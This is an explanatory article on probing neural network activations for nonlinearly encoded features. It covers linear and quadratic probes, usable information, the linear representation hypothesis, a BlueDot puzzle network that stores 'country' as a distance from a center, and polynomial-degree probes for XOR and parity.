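# Recovering nonlinearly encoded information from neural networks: the directions and operations needed

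## How a network stores information and how it is read out

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, every layer produces one activation vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation vector can contain thousands of numbers, none of them labeled. A property of the input, such as whether a sentence mentions a food, is called a feature. To find out whether a network holds information about a feature, one must find a calculation, called a readout, that recovers the feature from these numbers.

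A weighted sum of the activations is very often enough to read out the information a network stores. But a network can also hold information that no weighted sum reveals, and reading it out requires a nonlinear operation, such as squaring a number or multiplying two numbers. Showing that the network itself relies on the information is a separate problem from finding that operation, and usually a harder one.

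### Directions and probes

Most layers consist of many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

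Suppose a layer's activation vector has only two numbers, and the layer adds (1, 1) to it when a sentence mentions a food and (1, −1) when the sentence is a question. A statement about food then gives (1, 1), a question about something else gives (1, −1), a question about food gives (2, 0), and a sentence with neither property gives (0, 0). Neither number is enough to tell whether the sentence mentions a food, because the first is 1 for both the statement about food and the question about something else, and the second is 0 for both the question about food and the sentence with neither property. Their sum is enough, because it is 2 when the sentence mentions a food and 0 when it does not. This sum is the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 1), which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Up to a fixed scale, it is the projection of the activation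 vector on the direction (1, 1), where a direction is a fixed vector in activation space.

In a real network, researchers don't know the direction beforehand, so they train a linear probe to find it. They run the network on inputs whose feature values they know, record the activations at one layer, and fit weights and a threshold that predict the feature from those activations. Then they test the probe on inputs they did not use for fitting. Probing leaves the network's weights unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

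A linear probe can fail on very simple codes. Suppose a network stores a yes/no feature in a single number a, which is either +1 or −1 for yes and 0 for no. Any weight and threshold that put both +1 and −1 on the "yes" side also put 0 there, because 0 lies halfway between them. Squaring a separates yes from no, and so does taking its absolute value, which equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). A nonlinear probe can learn such a rule. It is usually either a small neural network, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe, or a quadratic probe, which uses the activations and their pairwise products.

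### Present, extractable, used

Saying that a network "represents" a feature can mean that its activations contain information about the feature, that some class of readouts can extract that information, or that the network's later computations use it. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

To say that a layer contains information about the input is a weak claim. The input and the weights together determine everything a layer produces, so a layer cannot add information about the input. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that if one step computes Y from X, and the next computes Z from Y alone, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer can lose information (a ReLU turns both −3 and −5 into 0), but it need not lose any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues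 (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two sentences give the same activations in BERT, an early transformer language model, then one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its activations. In that case the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. By the same standard, the raw pixels of a photograph already contain the answer to whether it shows a lion. Being able to decode objects from the retina does not mean that the retina recognises objects, and Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recall in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists call this kind of overinterpretation "decoding from the retina".

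Layers differ in how hard it is to extract information from them. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in each picture. A probe on the input pixels was wrong 99% of the time, while one placed after the last block of layers was wrong only 31% of the time, even though the information about the object cannot have increased between them.

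Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this observation into a definition. Fix a class V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction loss (negative log-probability) that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

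If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors whose errors follow a fixed normal distribution, it reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when the data is processed. For example, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher, and decrypting it creates usable information. A claim that information is extractable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which predictors can extract it. A feature is linearly accessible if a linear probe can extract it, while extracting a feature that needs a product or a square requires a larger class of predictors.

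A probe cannot establish whether a network uses the information it decodes, because that depends on the network's later computation. Testing this requires a causal intervention, which edits an activation, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared this test with linear probes in a vision transformer they had trained to count shapes in an image. The network keeps one activation vector for each small patch of the image. In the final layers, the probes decoded the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing these patches' vectors with those of the same patches from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on these patches, but the swap changed an answer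 of 1 to 2 or the reverse. Since Huang and Chang tried only linear probes, a nonlinear readout might have found more information in the middle layers. However, with three or four objects, some of the swaps moved the answer only part of the way, which suggests that the count in those layers was imprecise.

Language models show the same split between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations into component directions and tested which ones the probe used and which ones affected the model's answer. Removing components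 that met both conditions flipped the model's true/false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for components that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller over five repetitions, 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order was the same every time. So even when a probe's direction matters to the model, the model may not use much of what the probe reads.

### The linear representation hypothesis

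Linear probes succeed so often that many researchers treat linear storage as the normal case. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form. In a linear representation, each feature i has its own direction W_i, and the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where x_i is the value of feature i. The code for food and questions had this form. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear, so a feature can depend on the input in an arbitrarily complicated way. Being linearly represented is also slightly different from being linearly accessible, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) bases its analysis on this distinction.

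In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. He thought the weak form had considerable evidence but the strong form was speculative, and noted that finding many linear features does little to confirm the strong form. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the strong form, including features that lie on circles. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the weak form covers. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and to state whether the claim concerns how the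 feature is stored or whether the network uses it.

The main reason to expect linear storage is that a layer begins with weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. In the two-number example, a unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) outputs 1 for every sentence about food and 0 for every other. For the code where yes is either +1 or −1, this requires two units, one for each sign, and a further weighted sum to combine them. Elhage and colleagues add that a unit naturally produces directions when it matches its input against a template, and that directions may help a network generalise to new combinations of features.

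Parts of a transformer, including the final step that scores each possible next token, apply only a linear map to the activations. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature read through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace (the set of points one can reach by combining a few directions), whatever the context. To see what happens without that constraint, they trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. From other random starting points, the network instead learned a circular arrangement of the numbers, and the linear probe also succeeded.

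The experiment is more informative than the theorem, which covers only features that a weighted sum can recover and so comes close to assuming its conclusion. Some parts of a transformer also read information nonlinearly. The MLP blocks between attention steps take weighted sums, apply a nonlinear function and take weighted sums again, and one such block is enough to decode the +1/−1 code. Lee and colleagues note that the theoretical results they survey apply to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch.

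Could a network do better with a nonlinear code? Elhage and colleagues worked out an example that packs two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is 0.352. Multiply by 10 and the whole part, 3, gives x to within a tenth, while the remainder, 0.52, is y. Neural networks cannot round sharply, but steep slopes come close enough for the scheme to beat a linear one on accuracy even at Z = 3. Elhage and colleagues still doubted that large models do much of this. By their estimate the packing and unpacking would take 36 units before it paid off, training might never find it, and most later computation would have to unpack the numbers first. They offered this as intuition and called for experiments.

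A linearly accessible feature is not necessarily easy for later layers to use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains that a threshold may separate activations where the feature is true from those where it is false by an arbitrarily thin margin. A following MLP layer may then be unable to compute even whether two such features are both true in a form that a linear readout can recover.

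### What a gap between probes may mean

To find out whether a feature needs a nonlinear readout, researchers usually train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compare their scores. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did so at every layer of 25 language models, for a word's inflection (plural, past tense) and for its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Their linear probe was a regression with a penalty on large weights, which has an exact solution. Their MLP probe passed the activations through 64 ReLU units and a second set of weights. They also trained both kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word form a random label, and subtracted the control accuracy from the real one to get what they call selectivity. For dictionary forms the MLP probe was slightly more accurate than the linear probe but less selective, so part of its advantage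 was probably memorisation. (A strong enough probe may even compute the answer itself.)

The raw difference in accuracy between a nonlinear probe and a linear one is not a reliable measure of nonlinear encoding, although *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses it as one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe appeared to recover a language model's answer in six cases, but it also scored high on shuffled labels in all six, so they became null results. The choice of linear baseline matters as well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines its "probe gap" as the accuracy of an MLP minus that of the model's own output map applied to an earlier layer. A large gap could equally mean a nonlinear code or a linear one along directions that the output map does not use. Only a linear probe trained on that layer would distinguish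 the two.

The lack of a gap between the linear and MLP probes is also ambiguous. The feature is linearly accessible if both do well, but if both do badly, the network may have lost the information, or the code may be too hard for that MLP to learn from the available examples. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports such a case in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At the end-of-text position, which summarises the caption, an MLP probe recovered more about spatial relations than a linear probe in the early layers, but this advantage had disappeared by the tenth layer. The study concludes that the relation is lost there, and a separate probe at the word that states the relation supports this. The MLP probe did worse than the linear one on sparse word counts, so a more flexible probe does not always perform better.

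Even a real gap establishes only that some nonlinear readout works, and it is usually hard to tell which one from the weights of an MLP probe. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the form of a probe is a hypothesis about how the network arranges the information, and that a successful probe reveals more when its form is simpler. Most of the specific hypotheses use a few operations on projections. Here h is the activation vector, u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and u·h is the projection of h on u.

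- Threshold: compare u·h with a fixed number t, or keep only the excess over it, ReLU(u·h − t).
- Product: multiply two projections, (u·h)(v·h), which gives a positive number when their signs agree and a negative one when they differ.
- Squared length: square the projections on several directions and add them, (u·h)² + (v·h)², to get the squared distance from the origin within their subspace.
- Angle: treat u·h and v·h as the coordinates of a point in a plane and take the direction in which it lies from the origin, ignoring how far away it is.
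- Stepwise search: find the stored item that best matches h, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains.

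## A classifier that stores one feature as a distance

No linear probe can read a feature stored as +1 or −1 for yes and 0 for no, but that example didn't come from a trained network. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) provides a trained network that uses nearly the same code with yes and no swapped, so values near the middle mean yes and values far from it on either side mean no. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, announced the puzzle with the words "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." Because BlueDot designed the network to be an exception, the puzzle shows that such a code is possible but not how often one arises. Entrants had to find the one feature without a direction of its own, describe its geometry, and train a network with an even stranger encoding. More than a hundred people sent in correct answers, and several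 published their analyses.

The network starts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a pretrained sentence encoder that turns a short text into 384 numbers. Five further layers turn those numbers into eight independent probabilities, one for each yes/no feature: number, question, color, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several features at once ("Is Peru famous for its potatoes?" has at least three). The network predicts each feature with more than 95% accuracy. The puzzle concerns the output, after the ReLU, of a 64-unit layer in the middle of this stack.

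### Finding the feature

One solver trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe for every feature at this layer. On seven features, both probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.995. On country, the linear probe scored 0.487, about chance, and the MLP probe scored 0.987. Another solver compared neighboring layers and found that a linear probe predicted country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier, 43% at the puzzle layer and 96% one layer later.

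No simple rule tested on pairs of the other seven features predicts the country label. If one did, for example if country were true exactly when one but not both of food and person were true, the network would not need to store country separately, since later layers could compute it from the other two. The solver who had compared the probes tested this using only the labels, checking how often "exactly one", "both" or "at least one" of each of the 21 pairs matched the country label. The best of these 63 rules matched it 51.2% of the time. Country and food, which turn out to share a direction, are almost independent in the data, with their four combinations occurring 368, 386, 381 and 365 times in 1,500 sentences.

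Assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer average activation vector gave 49.5% accuracy, because the two averages are nearly identical. The linear probe fails for the same reason. Ranking sentences by the length of the whole activation vector alone worked better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because sentences that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. Distance evidently matters more in some directions than in others.

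### Reading a quadratic probe by its eigenvalues

The solver then fitted a quadratic probe. With all 64 activations it would have needed 2,080 squares and products, so the solver first reduced each activation vector to its coordinates z on eight principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. That leaves 36 squares and products. The probe's score is

s(z) = zᵀAz + w·z + b,

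where the symmetric matrix A contains the weights on the squares and products, w the ordinary linear weights, and b is a constant. It reached an AUROC of 0.973. With two components the score was 0.86, and it leveled off at 0.99 with about twelve.

Thirty-six weights are hard to interpret one at a time, but a change of axes gets rid of the products. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, its eigenvectors, each with a number λ₁, λ₂, …, its eigenvalue, such that

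zᵀAz = λ₁(q₁·z)² + λ₂(q₂·z)² + … + λ₈(q₈·z)².

The quadratic part of the score is now a weighted sum of squared projections, and the eigenvalues are the weights. If they all have the same sign, the boundary between yes and no is an ellipsoid and the probe measures a distance from its center, with some directions counting more than others. Eigenvalues of opposite sign give a saddle. The simplest saddle is a plain product, because

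z₁z₂ = ½(q₊·z)² − ½(q₋·z)², with q₊ = (1, 1)/√2 and q₋ = (1, −1)/√2,

so a probe that multiplies two projections has one eigenvalue of +½ and one of −½. And if a single eigenvalue dwarfs the others, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel walls, and one squared projection does almost all the work.

The linear weights only move the center. Along an axis with coordinate t, eigenvalue λ and linear weight c,

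λt² + ct = λ(t + c/2λ)² − c²/4λ,

which is the same curve centered on t = −c/2λ. This matters at a layer that follows a ReLU. Its activations are never negative, so the center of the cloud of points is not the zero vector.

For country, the solver found one positive eigenvalue and seven negative ones. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next largest. Because it is negative, the score drops as a point moves away from the center in either direction along that axis, so the "yes" region lies between two boundaries. An eigenvalue measures how sharply the score bends along an axis, not how widely the activations spread along it, so an axis with a large eigenvalue may still contribute little. The solver therefore tested this axis alone and got an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight axes together.

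To identify this axis, the solver converted q₁ back into a direction among the 64 activations and compared it with the directions that the linear probes had found for the other features. Its cosine similarity was 0.87 with the food direction, an angle of about 29 degrees, and no more than 0.4 with any other. Squaring the projection on the food direction itself, without fitting any more axes, predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. So one direction carries two unrelated features. The side of the center on which a sentence falls indicates whether it mentions a food, and its distance from the center indicates whether it mentions a country.

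### Magnitude, distance and fold

Other solvers described the code differently. One found that country was a distance from the center of a plane, and another that it was an exclusive-or (XOR) with food. These sound like rival accounts, but four points on a line are enough to reconcile the XOR with the magnitude. Let x be the position on the food axis, measured from the center, and give each combination of food and country one value:

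| Mentions a food | Mentions a country | Position x | Magnitude of x | x minus the midpoint of its food group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +2 | 2 | +0.5 |
| yes | yes | +1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| no | no | −2 | 2 | −0.5 |

x is positive when the sentence mentions a food, and |x| < 1.5 when it mentions a country. A country mention moves x toward zero, so x falls from 2 to 1 in sentences with a food and rises from −2 to −1 in sentences without one. The last column measures the position of x relative to the midpoint of its food group, which is 1.5 with a food and −1.5 without one. A sentence mentions a country when either it mentions a food or the last column is positive, but not both. The search through label pairs found nothing because this exclusive-or combines food with a position rather than with another of the eight labels.

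The discoverer of the XOR undid it by projecting each activation onto the axis along which country varies within a food group, then multiplying the result by +1 for sentences with a food and −1 for the rest. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 43% to 93%. In the table, the product is x times its own sign, which is |x|, so folding the line at its center is the same operation as measuring the distance from the center.

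The four points also show why the score is AUROC. A probe that labels a point "country" whenever x is below 1.5 gets three of the four right, which looks like partial success, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the country point has the higher x in two of the four pairings of a country point with a non-country point.

Including a third feature, sentiment, requires a plane. The solver found this plane by training a probe that reduced the 64 activations to k learned weighted sums and fed those to a small nonlinear network. With k = 2, the probe reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a probe that used all 64 activations. The first two principal components had shown only a shapeless cloud, because the other seven features also contribute to the spread. The two learned axes met at 61 degrees and had unequal lengths, so the solver replaced them with perpendicular axes of equal length before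 measuring distances. Sentences with a country then formed four small clusters around the center, and the other sentences lay farther out behind them. The direction from the center predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

In an extended version of the example, the country clusters are at (±0.8, ±0.6) and the others are at (±1.6, ±1.2), where the sign of the first coordinate gives food and the sign of the second gives sentiment. The country clusters are all at distance 1 from the center, and the others are all at distance 2. On the food axis, they project to ±0.8 and ±1.6 respectively, so the magnitude on that axis alone still separates them. If the outer points filled a whole circle of radius 2, the magnitude on one axis would not separate them, because a third of that circle projects to within 1 of the center. The real activations resemble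 the clusters more than the circle. With k = 1 the squeezed probe still reached 94.7%, so the second dimension adds only a little.

### Moving points across the boundary

The evidence so far comes from probes. To test whether the network uses the plane, the solver who found it edited the activations. Each activation vector splits into a position in the plane and a remainder in the other 62 dimensions. The solver held the remainder fixed and tried positions all over the plane. The network predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the center and "no country" outside it.

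Next the solver moved real sentences toward or away from the center without changing their direction from it. Moving inward flipped the network's country prediction for 82.1% of the sentences without a country, and moving outward flipped it for 99.2% of those with one. Only between 0.6 and 1.2% of the predictions for the other features changed.

The network might still have used a somewhat different plane from the probe's. To check, the solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations for each sentence, which is the direction in which a small edit changes that output fastest. This needs no probe or labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation among the gradients, so the network's own readout is very nearly planar. The gradient plane and the probe's plane overlapped by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about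 0.18. The remaining tilt between them may explain some of the failed inward edits. Less accurate probes, trained from other random starting points, had found planes that overlapped with the gradient plane by only about 0.33.

In a last test, the solver moved every sentence to the same average position in the plane. Country accuracy fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane, but the test doesn't quite establish that. The average position should lie near the center, where the network outputs yes. A network that output yes for every sentence would be right about half the time, and a faint second copy elsewhere might be too weak to change that output. The gradients are better evidence, since they would have pointed out of the plane if the network relied much on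 anything else.

The solver who described the code as an XOR ran an independent check with distributed alignment search. This method trains a direction so that swapping two inputs' projections onto it changes the output as predicted. Swapping a single coordinate was enough to flip the network's predictions, as the one-axis description implies.

### How the linear copy disappears and returns

Country is linearly accessible one layer before the puzzle layer and one layer after it, but not in the puzzle layer's output, because the layer's ReLU removes most of the linear signal. Before the ReLU, a linear probe can still recover country well. Nearly all of the signal it uses is in 53 of the 64 units. A linear probe on those 53 reached 98.1% accuracy, while one on the other 11 reached 47.6%. The 53 units are negative for almost every sentence, so the ReLU sets them to 0. For example, a unit that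 is −1 for sentences with a country and −3 for the rest would separate them perfectly before the ReLU but be 0 for all of them afterwards.

The distance code survives the ReLU. Classifying sentences by their distance from the center was 93.1% accurate before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate after it. The values before the ReLU are computed from the previous layer using only weighted sums, which can stretch or rotate an arrangement of points but cannot create a new nonlinear one. The previous layer must therefore already contain both copies of the feature, one linear and one encoded by distance, and the ReLU removes the linear one. Only 11 units still vary much after the ReLU, so it makes sense that the quadratic probe stopped improving at about twelve components.

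The next layer has to turn a distance back into something linear, and all it can do is take weighted sums and apply a ReLU. On a line, two units suffice. If x is positive or zero, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, which is positive. In both cases

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A constant inside each unit adds a threshold. The sum ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) is 0 at x = ±1 and 1 at x = ±2, so one minus this sum equals the country label for all four points in the table.

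A plane needs more units, facing in more directions. A unit that computes ReLU(u·h − t) outputs zero on one side of a line, and its output grows steadily with distance from the line on the other side. The solver who had edited the plane examined the 16 units of the next layer that matter most for country. Nearly all worked this way, with their lines placed around the center and their active sides facing outward.

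Adding up such units approximates the distance from the center. If n units have weight vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, and thresholds of zero, the unit facing angle θₖ outputs r·max(0, cos(θ − θₖ)) for a point at distance r and angle θ. Since max(0, cos) averages 1/π over a full turn, the n outputs add up to roughly nr/π. With four units the sum is |x| + |y|, a crude measure of distance that varies between r and 1.41r depending on the angle. With 16 units it stays between 5.03r and 5.13r, so points with the same sum lie nearly on a circle. In BlueDot's network, more units face some directions than others, which makes the boundary an ellipse.

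Computing distances in many dimensions takes a larger or deeper network. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, studied networks that must output 1 for points inside a ball and 0 for points outside it. Two successive ReLU layers can do this efficiently. The first approximates the square of each coordinate with short straight segments, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer turns that sum into a steep step at the ball's radius. For the sum of absolute values, the first layer needs no approximation because it can hold ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for every coordinate. Safran and Shamir proved that, for some input distributions in d dimensions, the mean squared error of a single ReLU layer followed by a weighted sum stays above a constant times 1/d⁴ unless the number of units grows exponentially with d.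 They also trained networks on 500,000 points in 100 dimensions. The deeper network learned the ball quite well, while networks with one ReLU layer did clearly worse even when they were much larger.

The puzzle network can read the feature stored as a distance with only one ReLU layer between the puzzle layer and its outputs. One layer is enough because the distance is measured in a plane, where a few directions cover every angle, and because the function that converts the final score into a probability acts as the threshold, so the network does not have to produce a sharp step from a weighted sum.

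### Stranger encodings

For the third task, solvers trained networks of their own, mostly by penalizing any arrangement from which a linear probe could read the chosen feature. Simple nonlinear decoders still read all of the following codes:

| Encoding | Linear probe | Decoder that still reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Country as two separate clumps in a plane | AUROC 0.52 | MLP probe, AUROC 0.97 |
| Country as a single cloud | AUROC 0.65 | MLP probe, AUROC 0.97 |
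| Country as an inner and an outer spherical shell | AUROC 0.62 | distance from the center, AUROC above 0.99 |
| Country as an inner and an outer tube around a helix | AUROC 0.60 | distance from the helix, AUROC 0.99 |
| Country in one of eight units, which three other features select | accuracy 64% | quadratic probe, accuracy about 99% |
| Sentiment as a ring in the difference between two layers | chance on the ring's two dimensions, but successful on all 64 | distance from the center |

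The low scores in the linear column took effort to achieve. The solver who built the spherical shells first trained the network to use three reserved units to place country sentences on the inner shell and the rest on the outer one. A distance readout then reached an AUROC of 0.9998, but so did a linear probe on the whole layer, and overwriting the three units barely changed the country output. The network had formed the shells but was still using a linear copy of the feature. The linear score fell to about 0.6, and the output began to follow edits to the three units, only after the solver penalized linear readability and also trained the later layers to respond to the shells. The solver who made the ring first tried to put it into an ordinary layer, where a distance readout classified sentiment with 98% accuracy and a linear probe still reached 93%. In networks of this size, training can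 readily produce a distance code, but a linear copy tends to remain unless training removes it.

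## The exclusive-or of two features

One solver of the BlueDot puzzle described country as the exclusive-or (XOR) of food and a position on the food axis. For two ordinary features, such as whether a sentence contains "not" and whether it begins with a certain name, XOR is the standard example of a function that no linear probe can compute from the features alone. But in 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes could read such XORs from a large language model almost perfectly. The model must have done the nonlinear step before the layer he probed, and it is still unclear why it would.

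### Four points and one product

Let a and b be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b and answers yes when the result exceeds a threshold t. To get XOR right it must answer yes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore

w₁ + w₂ > 2t.

It must answer no at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. Adding these two gives

w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t,

which contradicts the line above. The same proof works as a picture. The four points are the corners of a square, with the "yes" corners at the ends of one diagonal and the "no" corners at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross at the center, so a line that separated the two pairs would need the center on both of its sides. The best a line can do is cut off one corner and get three points out of four right.

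One product is enough. Write A = 2a − 1 and B = 2b − 1, so that yes is +1 and no is −1. Then AB is −1 when exactly one feature is true and +1 otherwise. In the original coding,

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

A single square also works, because A² and B² equal 1 at all four points, so (A + B)² = 2 + 2AB. When the activations lie exactly on the four points, the eigenvalues of a quadratic probe can't be used to distinguish a product from a squared projection. One can fit better than the other only if the activations scatter around those points.

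For a ReLU network the natural building block is "both are true", which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* writes as ReLU(a + b − 1). Two units then give

a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

The right-hand side is 0, 1 and 0 when a + b is 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The XOR of more than two features, known as parity, is true when an odd number of them are true. If s is the number of true features, the sum ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even, so N units can compute the parity of N features.

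### The lowest degree that works

The product ab is a polynomial of degree 2, and a linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a reason to measure an encoding's nonlinearity by its degree. They start from the last step of a language model, which multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix Λ to get a score for each possible next token. For any invertible matrix M, replacing h with Mh and Λ with ΛM⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged, because ΛM⁻¹Mh = Λh, although every number in the activation vector may change.

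Lee and Kondor prove the converse. Suppose two networks have activation vectors of the same length at this layer and give the same scores on every input. If their activations span the whole space and their output matrices have full rank, then exactly one invertible matrix turns the activations of one network into those of the other. If the last step also adds constants to the scores, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift. An invertible matrix followed by a shift is called an affine map.

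A statement about what a layer encodes should not depend on which of these interchangeable versions a researcher probes. So if a family of probes contains the function f(h), it should also contain f(Mh + c) for every invertible M and every shift c. Lee and Kondor also want the family to be small, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions. They prove that the only families meeting both conditions, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. For example, a family that contains the product h₁h₂ must also contain squares, because turning the axes by 45 degrees changes h₁h₂ into half the difference of two squares. It must also contain linear terms and a constant, because shifting the origin adds them.

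The lowest degree at which a probe succeeds is therefore the same in every coordinate system. To check this on XOR, Lee and Kondor took two numbers, each +1 or −1, and mapped them into 64 dimensions with a random affine map. The probe had to decide whether the numbers were equal, which is XOR with yes and no swapped. Linear probes scored 0.501, which is chance, and quadratic probes scored 1.000. A further change of coordinates made no difference.

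They also tested higher degrees with circular N-parity, which places 2N points evenly around a circle and labels them alternately yes and no. With N = 2, the points form the square of the XOR problem. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit the 2N training points, while those of degree N reached an accuracy between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points. Degree N is needed because the score must change sign 2N times around the circle, and a polynomial of degree d can do so at most 2d times. Parity over N separate yes/no features also needs degree N. Averaging a successful probe over all orderings of the features gives a polynomial of no higher degree in s, the number of yes features. This polynomial must change sign between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to N, so its degree is at least N.

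A probe with 64 ReLU units can also express the same functions after a change of coordinates, since its first layer can absorb M and c. The theorem excludes such probes only because the sum of two of them may need 128 units, so they do not form a family of weighted sums. In practice, the training of an MLP probe can still depend on the coordinates, even though the functions it can express do not. Lee and Kondor reduced activations from a small language model to 29 dimensions, applied 20 random affine maps, and retrained each kind of probe after every map. The AUROC varied across maps by about 0.004 for a quadratic probe and by 0.19 for an MLP.

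The exact symmetry also holds only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor show that if two networks' scores nearly agree, their final activations nearly match after a linear map, but they do not extend this result to earlier layers. They acknowledge that the right symmetries there may be weaker, richer or only approximate, and might allow other kinds of probe. Most researchers probe the middle of a network, where using polynomials is a reasonable convention but no proof supports it.

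The degree of a polynomial also does not measure how large a network must be to compute it. Eight ReLU units can compute the parity of eight features, even though this parity has degree 8 and a general polynomial of degree 8 in 64 dimensions has about 12 billion coefficients.

### Replacing thousands of products with one

Even a degree-2 probe takes a lot of computation to train when it can use every pair of activations. In n dimensions, a full quadratic probe has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 2,145 for n = 64 and more than 13 million for the 5,120 dimensions of a mid-sized language model. Lee and Kondor trained one on 512 dimensions in 44 minutes but found 768 dimensions infeasible with their computing power.

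The XOR of two linearly stored features needs only one of those products, provided the probe can choose its own directions. A rank-1 quadratic probe has the form

s(h) = α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + w₀.

A rank-one probe projects the activation onto two learned directions, u and v, multiplies the results, and adds the output of an ordinary linear probe. It has 196 parameters in 64 dimensions and 15,364 in 5,120. A rank-R probe sums R such products. If u and v are the same direction, the product is a square, so the probe can also read a feature stored as a distance along one axis, which is nearly how country was stored.

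Another way to save parameters is to keep only a few of the original squares and products, but that choice depends on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe with the 50 most useful terms, changed the coordinates, and let it use only the same 50 slots. It then did far worse than always predicting the average. A product of two projections, however, remains a product of two projections under any linear map. In a simulated task, probes had to recover a rectangle's area from a 64-dimensional encoding of its width and height. A rank-1 probe explained 98.4% of the variance, compared with 85.3% for a linear probe.

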